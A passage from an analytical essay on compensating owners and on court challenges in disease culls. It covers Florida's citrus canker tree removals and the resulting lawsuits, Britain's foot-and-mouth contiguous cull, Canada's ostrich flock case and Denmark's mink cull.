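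A homeowner with one tree received more for it than a grower received for an orange tree, but the gift card bought only a small replacement for a mature grapefruit tree and did not cover the years without fruit. Growers also had more reason to expect payment. In June 2006 the US Department of Agriculture announced another $100 million and made nursery owners eligible (*Johanns Announces $100 Million in Citrus Canker Compensation*, 2006). By October it had paid growers everything it had committed, according to Southeast AgNet's *US Ag Secty Johanns Canker Comp Comments* (2006). Most homeowners who went to court waited at least another 11 years for payment.

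The federal rules also tried to avoid rewarding the wrong behaviour. Some growers had begun to plant many small trees close together. APHIS, the Department of Agriculture's plant and animal health service, said it limited payment per acre because these growers would otherwise have received more than the land had lost, since output per acre is about the same whether trees are planted close together or farther apart. It also cut the lost-income payment by 5 per cent for growers who could have insured their trees against canker but had not, because full payment would have made insurance look unnecessary.

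### The homeowners' suits for payment

Some homeowners and local governments went to court to stop the felling. Other suits, filed on behalf of everyone in a county who had lost a healthy garden tree, asked only for money, so they did not delay the felling. These suits relied on a clause in Florida's constitution that requires the state to pay full compensation when it takes private property for a public purpose.

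Nursery owners had already won this argument after an earlier canker campaign, when Florida's Supreme Court found that the state had taken property by destroying healthy but suspect nursery plants. The legislature recorded the finding in the Florida Statutes, alongside its view that the destruction was a valid use of the state's powers. So the state could lawfully destroy a healthy plant and still owe its owner compensation.

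The agriculture department argued that garden trees exposed to canker were a public nuisance and had no value. Ronald Rothschild, a judge in Broward County, rejected this argument in February 2008, as Long (2008) reported in *A win for homeowners in citrus canker lawsuit*. He accepted that the department had the right to fell the trees and had acted in good faith, but found that it had not shown they were a nuisance. He left a jury to decide how much to pay the owners.

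The owners asked for between $280 for a six-foot tree and $930 for a ten-foot one, and the state again proposed zero. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Florida to pay $11.5 million for cutting citrus trees*, some jurors agreed with the state because they thought canker would have reached the trees eventually, while others thought that owners of trees that were healthy when felled deserved payment. The jury compromised on $86 a tree, about $34 more than owners had already received. The owners' lawyer, Robert Gilbert, objected that the law values property at the time of the taking and that the jury should never have heard predictions about the trees' future health.

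The state's economic argument was partly right, because a buyer who knew that canker was spreading through a neighbourhood would pay less for a citrus tree there. But the discount should depend on the risk, and only 2 per cent of the garden trees that crews felled in Orange County were infected. Infection was not certain even in Broward. John Haire, a homeowner who had fought the programme in court, kept his ten trees, and they stayed free of canker throughout the six years although they stood inside a destruction zone.

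Owners who won verdicts were not automatically paid. In 2012 an appeal court ruled that owners in Broward and Palm Beach counties had to ask the legislature to appropriate the money, the usual procedure for claims against Florida. In 2017 a bill to pay $100,144,915 in judgments, the Florida Senate's *HB 3767* (2017), died in committee. Legislative leaders instead put $37.4 million for Broward and Lee counties into the budget. CBS Miami's *Lawmakers Agree To Pay Millions For Lost Citrus Trees* quotes one representative on why they dropped Palm Beach: "We couldn't afford to pay all three of them." Governor Rick Scott then vetoed the $37.4 million. A year later he approved more than $52 million for Broward and Palm Beach, according to WUSF's *Thousands Of Florida Homeowners Will Be Paid For Lost Trees* (2018).

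The 2018 budget left out Lee County's owners, so they went back to court. A judge ordered the state to pay at once, and an appeals court agreed that withholding the money breached the constitution. The state appealed again. The legislature provided the money before Florida's Supreme Court ruled, and the justices dismissed the case as moot (Callies, 2020, *Citrus Legal Fight Dismissed After Payment*). The court never decided whether judges can compel payment when the legislature declines to appropriate the money.

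FOX 13's *Florida homeowners awarded $42 million for citrus trees destroyed by state* reports that a 2014 trial in Orange County valued each healthy tree at $344, and that interest and fees had raised the payment to about $700 by the time a court ordered distribution. Miami-Dade settled before its final trial. The owners' lawyers described the terms in PR Newswire's *Individuals Who Owned Residential Citrus Trees in Miami-Dade County that were Destroyed* (2022), and NBC Miami later reported that the lawyers had sent out about 97,000 cheques worth some $63 million.

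The table lists the five suits. The awards for Palm Beach and Lee come from LexisNexis' *In Re* and Claims Journal's *Florida Homeowners Awarded $20M for Cutting Down Healthy Trees* (2014). The split of the 2018 money comes from the trade magazine Citrus Industry. Callies gives a higher figure for Lee, $13.6 million plus interest, but at the $285.25 per tree that the court used to divide the money, the trees alone come to about $9.7 million.

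| County | Healthy trees | Owners | Value per tree | Award or settlement | Money provided | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broward | 133,720 | 58,225 | $86 | $11.5 million (2008) | $22 million (2018) | The Christian Science Monitor; Citrus Industry |
| Palm Beach | 66,493 | 20,000 to 40,000 | $210 | $14.0 million (2011) | $30 million (2018) | LexisNexis; Los Angeles Times; Citrus Industry |
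| Lee | 33,957 | 11,811 properties | $285 | $9.8 million (2014) | $19.2 million (2020) | Claims Journal; Callies |
| Orange | Over 60,000 | About 18,000 | $344 | About $20 million (2014) | $42 million (approved 2021) | FOX 13 |
| Miami-Dade | 247,972 | About 97,000 cheques | $297 | Settlement (2022) | $76.9 million | PR Newswire; NBC Miami |

In the four counties with verdicts, the final bill was about twice what juries had decided the trees were worth. The total for all five suits was roughly $190 million, including legal fees and interest. All five have ended and the payments are funded, so the remaining work is mostly tracing the people who are owed money. Matthew Wilson, whose parents lost their trees in Miami-Dade, had to ask for a new cheque because the one he received was made out to both parents after they had died.

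The suits left out some owners. The Miami-Dade settlement covered only trees felled from January 2000 onwards, though the campaign had started there in 1995, and it excluded any tree that officials had found infected.

### Britain's market-value payments

Nobody in Britain disputed that healthy hosts had value. Under the Animal Health Act 1981, farmers with infected animals were paid the animals' value just before infection, and owners of uninfected animals were paid their value just before slaughter. The agriculture department took this to mean market value, excluding future income. According to the National Audit Office, the department expected to pay £1.16 billion for 4.2 million animals. The average payment was around £125,000, and the largest was over £4 million.

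With the markets closed, valuers had no current prices to go by, and they expected animals to be scarce and expensive when trading resumed. The average valuation for cattle rose from about £500 in the first four weeks to about £1,500 in May, and for sheep from £100 to £300 by July. Some of the rise reflected the expected shortage, but the way officials appointed and paid valuers also contributed. The department let farmers choose a valuer from a local list, partly to encourage them to cooperate with early slaughter, and paid each valuer 1 per cent of the value of the stock, up to £1,500 a day. The valuers' professional body complained that some farmers were shopping around for the highest valuation.

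On 22 March 2001 the department introduced standard rates so that farmers could agree to slaughter without waiting for a valuer, but this made the problem worse. It set the rates within the top quarter of pre-outbreak prices and expected at least 70 per cent of farmers to accept them. Only 4 per cent did. The rates became a minimum, because farmers could take the standard sum for poor animals and have the good ones valued separately. The department withdrew the rates at the end of July.

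Farmers could claim nothing for lost income, and those who kept their animals were often the worst off. About 130,000 farms lay in areas where officials had restricted movement. Their owners could not sell, had to keep buying feed, and had no right to compensation, so they could end up worse off than neighbours whose healthy herds officials had killed. Farmers as a whole lost an estimated £355 million after all payments, about half of it because of these restrictions.

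The government tried to relieve these farms by paying for the slaughter of animals that were suffering because they could not be moved. This Livestock Welfare (Disposal) Scheme was voluntary, and at first it paid up to 90 per cent of the standard rates, which was generally thought to be more than an open market would have offered. By early April officials had noted that the payments gave farmers a reason to let their animals' condition become a welfare problem. Farmers applied to have 3.1 million animals killed, and the number of applications delayed urgent ones, so some suffering animals waited up to six weeks and others died first, leaving their owners with no payment. The scheme paid farmers £205 million and cost another £164 million to run.

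### Paying for poultry

Bird flu compensation goes mainly to people whose own flocks have the disease. The United States pays owners the appraised value of birds that officials order killed, but nothing for birds that die of the virus first. An owner who suspects an infection therefore has a reason to report it quickly, because the payment shrinks as more birds die. The payment does not cover income lost during the weeks or months when the sheds stand empty.

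Full payment could also make owners careless about keeping the virus out, so American rules attach conditions. Larger farms must have a biosecurity plan, a written set of precautions against bringing in infection. Since the end of 2024, a commercial farm that has had the virus must also pass an inspection of its precautions before it restocks, or it will not be paid if the virus returns.

Canada pays owners market value for culled animals, up to a maximum for each species, which is C$3,000 per ostrich. The limit controls the cost of a cull and prevents the inflated valuations that Britain saw, but it underpays owners whose birds are worth more, whether as breeding stock or for some other use that ordinary buyers don't recognise. The owners of one ostrich farm in British Columbia fought a cull order through the courts even though they could have claimed this compensation.

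### Would better pay have bought consent?

Suppose a host is worth W to its owner, counting market value, lost income and attachment, and the government offers P. The owner can comply, or can resist at a cost c with a chance q of saving the host. If an owner who resists and loses still gets the payment, as Florida's homeowners did, complying is the better choice when

P > W − c/q

If an owner values a garden tree at $300 and would have to spend $20 worth of time for a one-in-ten chance of saving it, any payment above $100 is enough. An owner attached enough to value the tree at $2,000 would need a payment of $1,800. If a lawyer or a local government carries the $20 cost instead, the payment has to approach the full value the owner puts on the tree. A modest payment can therefore satisfy most scattered owners but stop being enough once they organise. This calculation leaves out anger and principle,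 which can make resisting worthwhile even when it has no chance of success.

The British welfare scheme is good evidence that price matters to people who keep animals for a living. Farmers offered more than three million animals, over a million of which were ineligible or later withdrawn, and applications fell as the rates came down. Some Florida homeowners also said money was the issue. In *Legislature Compensates Lee, Broward Residents For Lost Citrus Trees* (Meszaros, 2017), Lois Stroh, who lost the one citrus tree on her lawn in Lee County, said that she and her neighbours understood the state's effort to control the disease and "did not fight that", only the compensation. But she was a plaintiff in a suit for payment and spoke 14 years after the felling. Homeowners who had tried to keep the crews out might have answered differently.

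Britain's contiguous cull is the main evidence against the argument, because money alone does not explain why some owners consented and others refused. The government paid bystander owners market value, often on generous valuations, and still met considerable resistance. Farmers in Dumfries and Galloway, in south-west Scotland, accepted the same kind of cull on the same legal basis for payment. The National Audit Office credits the way officials there involved local farmers and organisations.

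Generous payment can weaken prevention. In the same symbols, a precaution that costs k and lowers the chance of losing the host by r is worth taking, for an owner who thinks only of money, when r × (W − P) is greater than k. If the payment equals the full loss, that owner has no reason to take any precaution. But this applies mainly to owners who can affect their own risk. A homeowner in Miami could do almost nothing about a neighbour's infected tree 1,900 feet away, so full payment would have done little harm to prevention. The argument for paying less is much stronger for the owner of an infected flock, but there the American approach of paying well and requiring precautions seems better than paying badly.

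Nurseries fall between these cases, because their owners can sometimes protect their plants, though at a high price. Florida's agriculture department told a jury that nursery owner Gary Mahon could have avoided losing more than 160,000 citrus plants by moving them into greenhouses, as a 2008 law against citrus greening required. Greening is an incurable, insect-borne disease. The jury awarded him $1.2 million, or about $7.50 a plant, and the department said it would appeal, according to WFSU's *Florida faces a $1.2 million verdict for killing citrus trees* (2022).

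In a similar dispute in California, Mark Collins is suing for up to $3 million after state workers destroyed more than 32,000 plants at his nursery in January 2026. They did so because a case of greening about five miles away had put part of the nursery in a quarantine zone. Reason's *California Says It Detected a Disease-Carrying Bug* (2026), which is sympathetic to Collins, reports his claim that he was offered only impossible choices, such as moving every tree into insect-proof structures. The state says he chose not to follow rules that apply to all citrus nurseries in the zone. If he could have complied at a reasonable cost, paying him in full would reward nurseries for breaking the rules. But if he couldn't, the rule amounted to an order to destroy healthy plants, and he has much the same claim as Florida's homeowners.

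Paying owners properly in Florida would not have been prohibitively expensive. At $300 for each of the 620,377 healthy garden trees, close to the figure in three of the five counties, the state would have paid about $186 million. That would have been a large addition to the budget, about 40 per cent of the $468 million that governments had spent on eradication by December 2005, but the state eventually paid roughly as much anyway in late awards, interest and lawyers' fees. With the money budgeted from the start, the department could have offered it while crews were still asking owners to let them in.

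## Court challenges to destruction orders

Florida owners' suits for payment did not stop officials from felling trees. Other owners asked judges to stop the destruction itself, usually through an injunction, a court order forbidding an action. Because a full case can take years, they often asked first for a temporary order, also called a stay, to keep the tree or animal alive until the judges decided. Judges have good reason to grant one, since a felled tree cannot be restored if the owner later wins. But the infection can keep spreading while the order lasts, affecting people who are not part of the case.

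### Florida's law before the Broward suits

Two older cases about another citrus disease shaped the canker litigation. *Haire v. Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services* (Pariente, 2004), the Florida Supreme Court opinion that eventually settled the main dispute, takes its legal test from a 1957 challenge to a rule against spreading decline, a root disease caused by a microscopic worm. The rule made growers destroy healthy trees near diseased ones. The court held that the state could destroy property without paying for it only "within the narrowest limits of actual necessity". It struck the rule down because the worm moved only about 36 feet a year, so the healthy trees were no immediate danger to the next grove. In 1959 it added that, because the disease spread so slowly, owners must have a hearing before anyone cut down their trees.

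Canker spreads much faster, which helped the state. In 1985 two appeal courts let the agriculture department fell healthy trees within 125 feet of an infected one under an "immediate final order", which takes effect without a prior hearing. In March 2000 the Florida District Court of Appeal upheld immediate orders against a farm on the same reasoning in *Sapp Farms, Inc. v. Florida Dept. of Agriculture and Consumer Services*. Whether the state had to hold a hearing first therefore depended on how fast the disease spread, while payment affected only how strong the state's reasons had to be.

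### The first Broward injunction

The department adopted the 1,900-foot rule as a policy on 1 January 2000, after an advisory task force had unanimously recommended it. In September it began issuing immediate final orders under the policy, which officials handed to owners or fixed to their front doors. According to the appeal court's opinion, *Florida Dept. of Agriculture & Consumer Services v. City of Pompano Beach* (Hazouri, 2001), seven local governments in Broward County, including the county itself, sued with some of their residents on 27 October. They argued that the department was taking property without payment or a fair procedure and that science did not support the radius.

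Some owners had found the orders hard to understand. Carolyn Seligman learned that her trees would be felled when two men arrived to do it. The department said it had posted an order on her door, and she accepted that she might have thrown it away without realising what it was. She got another copy and obtained a stay from the appeal court. John Haire, whose name later became attached to the litigation, rang the department's hotline and learned that his tree was 1,825 feet from an infected one, which put it 75 feet inside the circle.

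The trial judge ruled for the owners on 17 November 2000, according to Kamprath's *Addressing the Shaky Legal Foundations of Florida's Fight Against Citrus Canker* (2005). His injunction barred the department from felling healthy trees in Broward but let it keep felling visibly infected ones. He found that the department had skipped the formal steps for making a rule, that its orders denied owners a fair procedure, and that it had changed the meaning of "exposed". Florida's legislature had defined an exposed tree as one "harboring the citrus canker bacteria" because it stood near infected trees, but the department applied the word to every tree within 1,900 feet of an infected one. The legislature's definition would have required the department to identify which healthy-looking trees carried the bacterium, and it had no way to do so.

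The appeal court reversed the injunction on 11 July 2001 without deciding whether the trial judge was right on the merits. It held that the owners had gone to the wrong place, because Florida law requires people to use administrative remedies before asking an ordinary trial court to intervene. Owners who had received an order should have appealed directly to the district court of appeal, which could suspend the order, and those who had not yet received one had nothing to challenge. Objections to the rule itself belonged before an administrative law judge, who hears disputes about government agencies.

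That route suited one owner disputing one order better than thousands of owners with the same objection. Still, the homeowners and local governments made progress when they took it. According to Kamprath, the administrative law judge found the department's rules too vague, and the department began the formal process of making a new rule. Local governments challenged the new rule too. The department had got rid of the injunction but still had no settled rule for felling healthy trees.

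### The 2002 law and the county-wide warrants

In 2002 the legislature ended the argument over the 1,900-foot rule by writing it into law. The law defined a tree as exposed if it was "located within 1,900 feet of an infected tree", whether or not it carried the bacterium. With each order, the department had to give the owner the location of the infected tree, the laboratory report on it and its distance from the owner's trees. The owner then had ten days to obtain a stay from an appeal court. The court would consider only whether the tree cited in the order was infected and whether the owner's trees were within the distance, so owners could no longer argue that felling them was a bad idea.

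The same 2002 law was also meant to solve the problem of access. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and requires a warrant to describe the place to be searched. The law let a judge issue one warrant for an area as large as a county, lasting up to six months, and let the department's contractors serve it.

The Haires, other homeowners, several local governments and a commercial grower, Brooks Tropicals, challenged both parts. Trial judge Leonard Fleet ruled for them on 24 May 2002 after a ten-day hearing. He wrote that the programme returned Florida to a time when individual rights were "at the mercy of a whim of royalty", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *In Florida's War Against Canker, Judge Squashes Seeds of Tyranny*. Fleet found the science behind the radius unsound and held that the state could not destroy healthy trees without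 full payment. He forbade the department to enter private property anywhere in Florida without a valid warrant, and ruled out county-wide warrants.

The department responded with applications that named individual properties. *Florida Dept. of Agriculture and Consumer Services v. Haire* (Warner, 2003), the appeal court's opinion reviewing Fleet's orders, describes two of them. In the first, the department asked to search 7,402 properties in one township, where it had already surveyed 2,350 properties and found 50 infected trees on 47 of them. Another judge approved the warrants on condition that crews felled only infected trees. Fleet blocked them because he saw no real difference between one warrant for 7,402 homes and 7,402 warrants based on a single application.

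The department then applied for warrants for only 69 properties, with laboratory reports showing visibly infected trees at each. Fleet refused these as well, partly because they too were on one application. The litigation was now protecting infected trees as well as healthy ones, which is hard to defend even for someone who thinks 1,900 feet was far too long. Mark Fagan, the programme's spokesman, called the court's conditions "very cumbersome, very inefficient" in the Herald-Standard's *Florida wages war on citrus canker*, and the complaint was fair in this case.

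On 15 January 2003 the appeal court reversed most of Fleet's decision and upheld the 1,900-foot law, but it agreed with him that county-wide warrants were unconstitutional. The department had argued that canker was an emergency and that its inspectors needed no warrant. Warner rejected this partly because crews often left infected trees standing for days, weeks or months after inspectors had identified them, which was more than enough time to obtain a warrant. The court allowed one application to cover many properties if it listed each one and gave a judge sufficient reason to authorise the search.

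### The ruling in Haire

The owners appealed to the Florida Supreme Court, which upheld the law on 12 February 2004. All six justices who took part agreed on the result. The state had not challenged the lower court's decision against county-wide warrants, so that part of the decision stood.

The main issue was how closely judges should examine the law. The owners wanted them to apply the strict standard from the 1957 case, under which the state had to show it needed to destroy every tree within 1,900 feet. The department said the law needed only a reasonable relationship to a legitimate aim, such as protecting the citrus industry. The court chose the more lenient test because the state was paying for the trees. As Warner had put it, an owner who is compensated has exchanged one form of property for another instead of simply losing it.

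The owners replied that $55 or $100 a tree was a token sum, and that even this depended on the legislature providing the money. Pariente answered that the statutory sum was only a minimum, that juries could award more, and that the state owed full compensation whether or not the legislature had set money aside. The state's lawyers conceded this last point at the hearing.

Under the lenient test, the quality of the science mattered much less than it had to Fleet. The legislature had a published, peer-reviewed study and the task force's advice. According to the evidence in the case, felling trees within 125 feet of a diseased tree caught only 30 to 41 per cent of the infection that spread from it, while felling within 1,900 feet would catch 95 per cent. The owners' experts, one in econometrics and one in geostatistics, disputed the methods, but the justices held that choosing between scientific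 views was the legislature's job. The owners' lawyers conceded that the legislature could adopt the radius under this test. The court therefore decided that 1,900 feet was a reasonable choice, without deciding whether it was the best one.

Warner thought the owners would not have won under the strict test, because they had attacked the study without proposing another way to eradicate canker. That is a weakness in their case, but the state knew far more about the disease than they did. Modellers worked out shorter radii and risk-based felling more than a decade after this trial, using field data that the eradication programme had collected.

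The court also rejected the demand for a hearing before felling. It reasoned that the 1959 ruling on the slow-moving worm did not apply because canker can travel far on wind and rain, and that owners could still appeal against an order before crews acted on it. By then, such appeals had little chance of success. In *Harvey v. Department of Agriculture & Consumer Services* (2003), the Florida District Court of Appeal disposed of one owner's appeal in a few lines by citing Warner's opinion.

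In the ruling, judges examined the law more leniently because owners would receive full compensation. But most owners had not yet been fully paid, and those in Broward did not receive the money juries awarded them until 2018. A court could have avoided this problem by requiring the state to set aside a realistic sum before crews felled any trees, with a jury settling the exact amount later. Once the money was in place, this would have delayed the programme only slightly.

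Kamprath draws the opposite conclusion, that the court should abandon its 1957 precedent and let the state destroy garden trees for a token payment or none. This approach rests on US Supreme Court precedent, and the closest case is *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). The US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that required owners to destroy red cedars near apple orchards, because the cedars harboured a disease that ruined apples but did not harm the cedars. It held that a state could sacrifice one kind of property to save another of greater public value. Florida's garden trees were similar, since canker mattered much less to their owners than to growers. But if destroying healthy trees costs the state nothing, officials have little reason to ask whether a shorter radius would be enough.

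Kamprath also reports that some owners sued for payment partly to end the felling, hoping the total would grow so large that the state could no longer afford the programme. Their suits did not stop any crews.

### How much time the Florida suits cost

Accounts of the delay differ. The National Research Council says a judge stopped tree removal in early 1998, which led to a moratorium. The Produce News' *For Florida agency, canker eradication program not easy to relinquish* refers to two years of legal action by Broward homeowners. Adams, Keenan and colleagues (2007) report in *The Legal Basis for Regulatory Control of Invasive Citrus Pests in Florida* that courts barred the state from felling healthy garden trees for two 18-month periods between 2000 and 2004.

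According to the rulings, which are a firmer source for the dates, the first injunction lasted from 17 November 2000 to 11 July 2001 and Fleet's from 24 May 2002 to 15 January 2003, so each stood for almost eight months before an appeal court reversed it. Adams and colleagues report longer periods, which are plausible if they include the time after each reversal. The first injunction and Fleet's ruling were 18 months apart, and for the second half of that time the department was still defending its rule before the administrative law judge. The account of 1998 is harder to reconcile with the rulings. Hazouri's history of the programme mentions no court order from that year, so the moratorium may have been mainly the department's own decision.

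A third injunction followed in the same litigation. After the appeal court upheld the 1,900-foot law, the owners argued that the department's diagnoses were unreliable because its staff handled samples carelessly and skipped necessary tests. The trial judge barred the department from felling any citrus tree in Miami-Dade, Broward or Palm Beach counties based on samples it had already collected. He also told it which laboratory tests to run and how to measure the distance between trees. The Florida District Court of Appeal reversed this order in *Florida Department of Agriculture & Consumer Services v. Haire* (2004) on 21 January 2004, three weeks before the Supreme Court's ruling, for the same reason as in 2001: the owners should have used the administrative route.

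The Florida Senate's *SB 2484* (2004) then exempted the department's tree removals from the procedure for challenging agency rules, the same procedure that the appeal court had faulted owners in 2001 for not using. It also stopped local governments from using their own regulations to restrict the removals.

The same act replaced county-wide warrants with "agriculture warrants", which had to identify each property by address or parcel number. One application could cover any number of properties in a county, and a property's location in a quarantine area could be sufficient grounds. The warrants lasted 60 days and did not allow crews inside occupied homes or onto the land at night. Officials got nearly the coverage that the county-wide warrants had promised, but a judge now had a list of properties to check. The legislature could have created this system in 2000, but it arrived only months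 before the hurricanes of 2004.

### Britain's power to kill uninfected animals

In Britain the dispute was about the wording of the Animal Health Act 1981. The Act let the minister order the slaughter of animals that had foot-and-mouth disease, were suspected of having it, had been in contact with infected animals, or appeared to the minister to have been "in any way exposed" to the infection. It did not expressly allow slaughter just because a farm bordered an infected one.

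Opponents of the contiguous cull therefore argued that the Act did not cover uninfected stock unless officials had some reason to think those particular animals had met the virus. The government could answer that foot-and-mouth virus travels on the wind, on vehicles and on people, so a neighbour's animals were exposed because of their location. The phrase "appeared to the minister" also gave officials wide discretion, because a court would ask whether the minister could reasonably have thought the animals exposed, rather than decide for itself whether they were. On that reading, the contiguous cull was probably lawful for most neighbours. Its legality was much more doubtful where a hill, a river or several empty fields separated two farms, or where enough time had passed that infected animals would already have fallen ill.

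Peter Kindersley, an organic farmer, challenged the contiguous cull policy as a whole, but his case did not lead to an order suspending it, and the cull continued. In the Upton case of June 2001, one owner refused to let officials slaughter her animals, and the High Court declined the government's request for an injunction. The ruling did not declare the contiguous cull unlawful, but it showed that the ministry could not count on a court to enforce the policy against every holding.

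A Florida homeowner who wanted to stop the state had to find a lawyer and file a claim, whereas a British farmer could refuse and leave the ministry to persuade a judge. Every refusal could delay the government, even if the farmer had no sound legal argument. The epidemic was also so short that a lawsuit could easily outlast the reason for the slaughter, since animals that stayed healthy for several weeks were unlikely to have caught the virus from the original infection.

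Parliament removed the doubt about the wording with the Animal Health Act, which became law in November 2002, over a year after the last case of foot-and-mouth disease. The act let ministers slaughter any animals they thought should be killed to prevent the disease from spreading, whether or not the animals had been exposed. It also gave officials a clearer way to obtain warrants when owners refused entry. The new power doesn't necessarily show that the old one was too narrow, because governments also legislate to avoid repeating a dispute. But both Florida and Britain first destroyed hosts within a certain distance under laws that referred to exposure, and both later changed the law so that officials no longer had to show exposure.

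### Canada's ostriches

Canada's Health of Animals Act lets the authorities destroy animals that have a disease, are suspected of having it, or have been close to others that do. On 31 December 2024, after two dead ostriches tested positive for bird flu, the Canadian Food Inspection Agency ordered Universal Ostrich Farms in Edgewood, British Columbia, to kill its whole flock by 1 February 2025.

The owners argued that the agency had used its power unreasonably, not that it lacked the power. They said it had applied its stamping-out policy without looking properly at their birds. The virus had killed 69 ostriches by mid-January, but the more than 300 survivors appeared healthy. The owners believed these birds had become immune and were valuable for antibody research, and they wanted the agency to test the flock and exempt it from the cull. The agency replied that birds without symptoms could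 still carry and spread the virus, and that Canada's access to export markets depended on a consistent policy.

On 31 January, a day before the deadline, the Federal Court suspended the order. Before granting a stay, Canadian judges ask whether the case raises a serious issue, whether the applicant would suffer harm that money could not repair, and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision on the stay. An order to kill a flock easily meets the second condition. The third was easier for the owners to meet than it had been in Florida, because the birds were on one farm under quarantine.

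The owners then lost every ruling on the merits. In May the Federal Court found both the policy and its application to the farm reasonable. The court asked only whether the agency had good enough reasons, not whether killing the birds was the best decision, and it gave weight to the agency's scientific expertise. The Federal Court of Appeal suspended the cull again while it considered the case, and in August it unanimously dismissed the appeal. In September the Supreme Court of Canada issued another temporary stay, while supporters gathered at the farm. On 6 November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. That night marksmen working for the agency began shooting the birds.

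The Supreme Court's refusal came 310 days after the destruction order, which the agency had meant to carry out within about a month. The owners could argue that the survivors' apparent health over those months proved them right, and the agency could reply that a healthy-looking flock may still harbour the virus. Testing the birds would have given some evidence either way, and without it both claims are weaker. A negative result would not have guaranteed that every bird was virus-free, but it might have persuaded some people that the decision was based on this flock and not only on a general policy.

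### Denmark's mink

Denmark's government had healthy mink killed across the country before it obtained the legal power to order this. On 4 November 2020 the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that farmers must kill all the country's mink, more than 15 million animals. A mutated form of the coronavirus had passed from mink to people, and health officials feared that it would make future vaccines less effective. At the time, Danish law allowed the authorities to order culls only on infected farms and in a zone around them.

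The government admitted within days that the order had no legal basis. It could not win the three-quarters majority in parliament that it needed to rush a law through, so it had to use an ordinary bill, which did not pass until late December. By then farmers had killed nearly all the mink. Many had complied because they believed the order was binding, and the government had offered a bonus for killing quickly. The agriculture minister resigned in November. In June 2022 an official commission of inquiry found that Frederiksen's announcement had been grossly misleading, though it did not find that she knew the order had no legal basis. She received a reprimand.

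No temporary injunction held up the Danish cull, so the government avoided the delay that Florida and Canada faced, but it did so by depriving the bystander owners of any useful chance to object. If officials knew that an unlawful order would bring only a reprimand about 20 months later, they would be strongly tempted to act first in the next emergency. The Danish cull led to a minister's resignation and years of controversy, but neither could restore the herds.

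### Why owners lose and still gain time

The table compares the main challenges and the Danish order. Where a court stopped destruction, the dates run from the first order to the ruling that reversed or ended it.

| Case | Legal power | Main objection | Court orders and delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, first Broward suit | Agriculture department's 1,900-foot policy | No proper rule; law covered only trees carrying canker | Injunction, November 2000 to July 2001 | Reversed because owners used the wrong route |
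| Florida, Haire | 2002 law with 1,900-foot radius | Weak science, token payment, no prior hearing, blanket warrants | Injunction, May 2002 to January 2003 | Radius upheld in 2004; county-wide warrants struck down |
| Britain, Upton | Animal Health Act 1981 | Uninfected animals did not fall under the Act | Government needed a court order and failed to get it | Owner won; national policy continued |
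| Canada, Universal Ostrich Farms | Health of Animals Act | Agency ignored the condition of this flock | Several stays, January to November 2025 | Cull order upheld |
| Denmark, mink | None outside infected farms and their zones | Government had no power over healthy herds | None | Parliament passed a law after the cull |

Judges decide temporary orders and final rulings on different grounds. In a final ruling on a disease programme, they mostly ask whether officials had the power to act and used it reasonably, and officials backed by scientific advice usually meet that test. When judges consider a temporary order to halt destruction, they weigh the owner's loss, which is certain and permanent if destruction goes ahead, against the harm from waiting, which is uncertain and falls on people elsewhere.

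Suppose the owner has a probability p of winning the case, would lose D if officials destroyed the host first, and would cause others an expected loss H by keeping it until the ruling. If a judge wants to keep the expected cost of a wrong decision as low as possible, a temporary order is justified when

p × D > (1 − p) × H

If an owner has a one-in-ten chance of winning, an order to halt the felling is justified only if the owner's loss would be more than nine times the harm from delay. This may well be true for a single healthy garden tree, since it is probably uninfected and the crew can fell the others around it. It is much less likely for a whole county. The owners' losses add up tree by tree, but the harm can grow faster, because trees left standing over a large area include many with undetected infections that keep spreading from tree to tree. Fleet evidently thought the owners had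 a strong case, which would justify a broader order, but the appeal courts disagreed with him on the main points.

Stays for individual owners, like the one Seligman obtained, are therefore a better safeguard than a countywide injunction. They protect people whose trees officials may have measured or diagnosed wrongly, while the rest of the campaign continues. But they favour owners who read the notice in time and can afford to act on it, and they don't help people who object to the rule itself. A government could address that objection by settling the radius, the compensation and the warrant procedure before an outbreak, when a court can examine them without delaying crews.

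Better preparation would probably have saved Florida much of its lost time, since two of the three grounds for the injunction of November 2000 concerned a rule that the department had not properly adopted and a definition that did not fit the rule. It would not have prevented every delay. Canada had a clear law, an established policy and a compensation scheme, yet one determined owner held up a cull for ten months. But that delay affected one quarantined farm, while the Florida injunctions kept healthy trees standing across a county and then hindered crews throughout the state.

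## Refusal, protest and political pressure

An owner can delay a cull without going to court. If a farmer won't open the gate, the slaughter team has to persuade the farmer, get a warrant or bring the police, which delays its work on other farms. Refusals also attract news coverage and supporters. A minister who expects to win any lawsuit may still decide that a policy has become too unpopular or too slow to enforce.

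### Britain's farmers and the calf Phoenix

Farmers' resistance to the contiguous cull grew in April 2001, a few weeks after the cull began. Many farmers saw no point in killing apparently healthy animals while infected carcasses lay rotting on farms for up to a week, according to Farmers Weekly's *Contiguous culling discord* (2001). The National Beef Association, a producers' group, complained at the end of the month that only a quarter of the 425,000 cattle slaughtered so far had come from infected farms, as Farmers Weekly's *Contiguous cull 'needless'* (2001) reported.

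Some vets shared these doubts. Dick Sibley, president of the British Cattle Veterinary Association, practised in Devon, where there were about three contiguous farms for each confirmed case. He said the agriculture ministry defined contiguous farms there to suit its own convenience, and that any competent vet could pick out the farms at real risk. Other farmers thought the cull was right. David Richardson of Jedburgh, in southern Scotland, lost 1,800 sheep and 300 cattle. He believed they would have caught the disease anyway and that killing them had stopped it spreading locally.

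Nobody knows how many farmers refused. Estimates used in simulations by Tildesley and colleagues imply that 10% to 30% of neighbouring farms kept their animals, depending on the region. Only some of those farmers had refused, since officials also ran short of staff and later granted exemptions.

The most famous refusal was over a calf. Officials slaughtered Philip and Michaela Board's herd of 15 cattle at Membury in Devon because a nearby farm was infected. On Monday 23 April, a white heifer calf was found alive after five days beside her dead mother. When officials said they would come back to kill her, the Boards refused permission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cute Calf Helps Limit Livestock Slaughter*. Newspapers called her Phoenix. Starr's *Phoenix*, an article critical of the public's sentimentality, quotes a ministry spokesman's reply: "Phoenix has to die." A regional director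 of the National Farmers' Union, which had previously backed rapid and extensive slaughter, said killing her would make King Herod look like a humanitarian.

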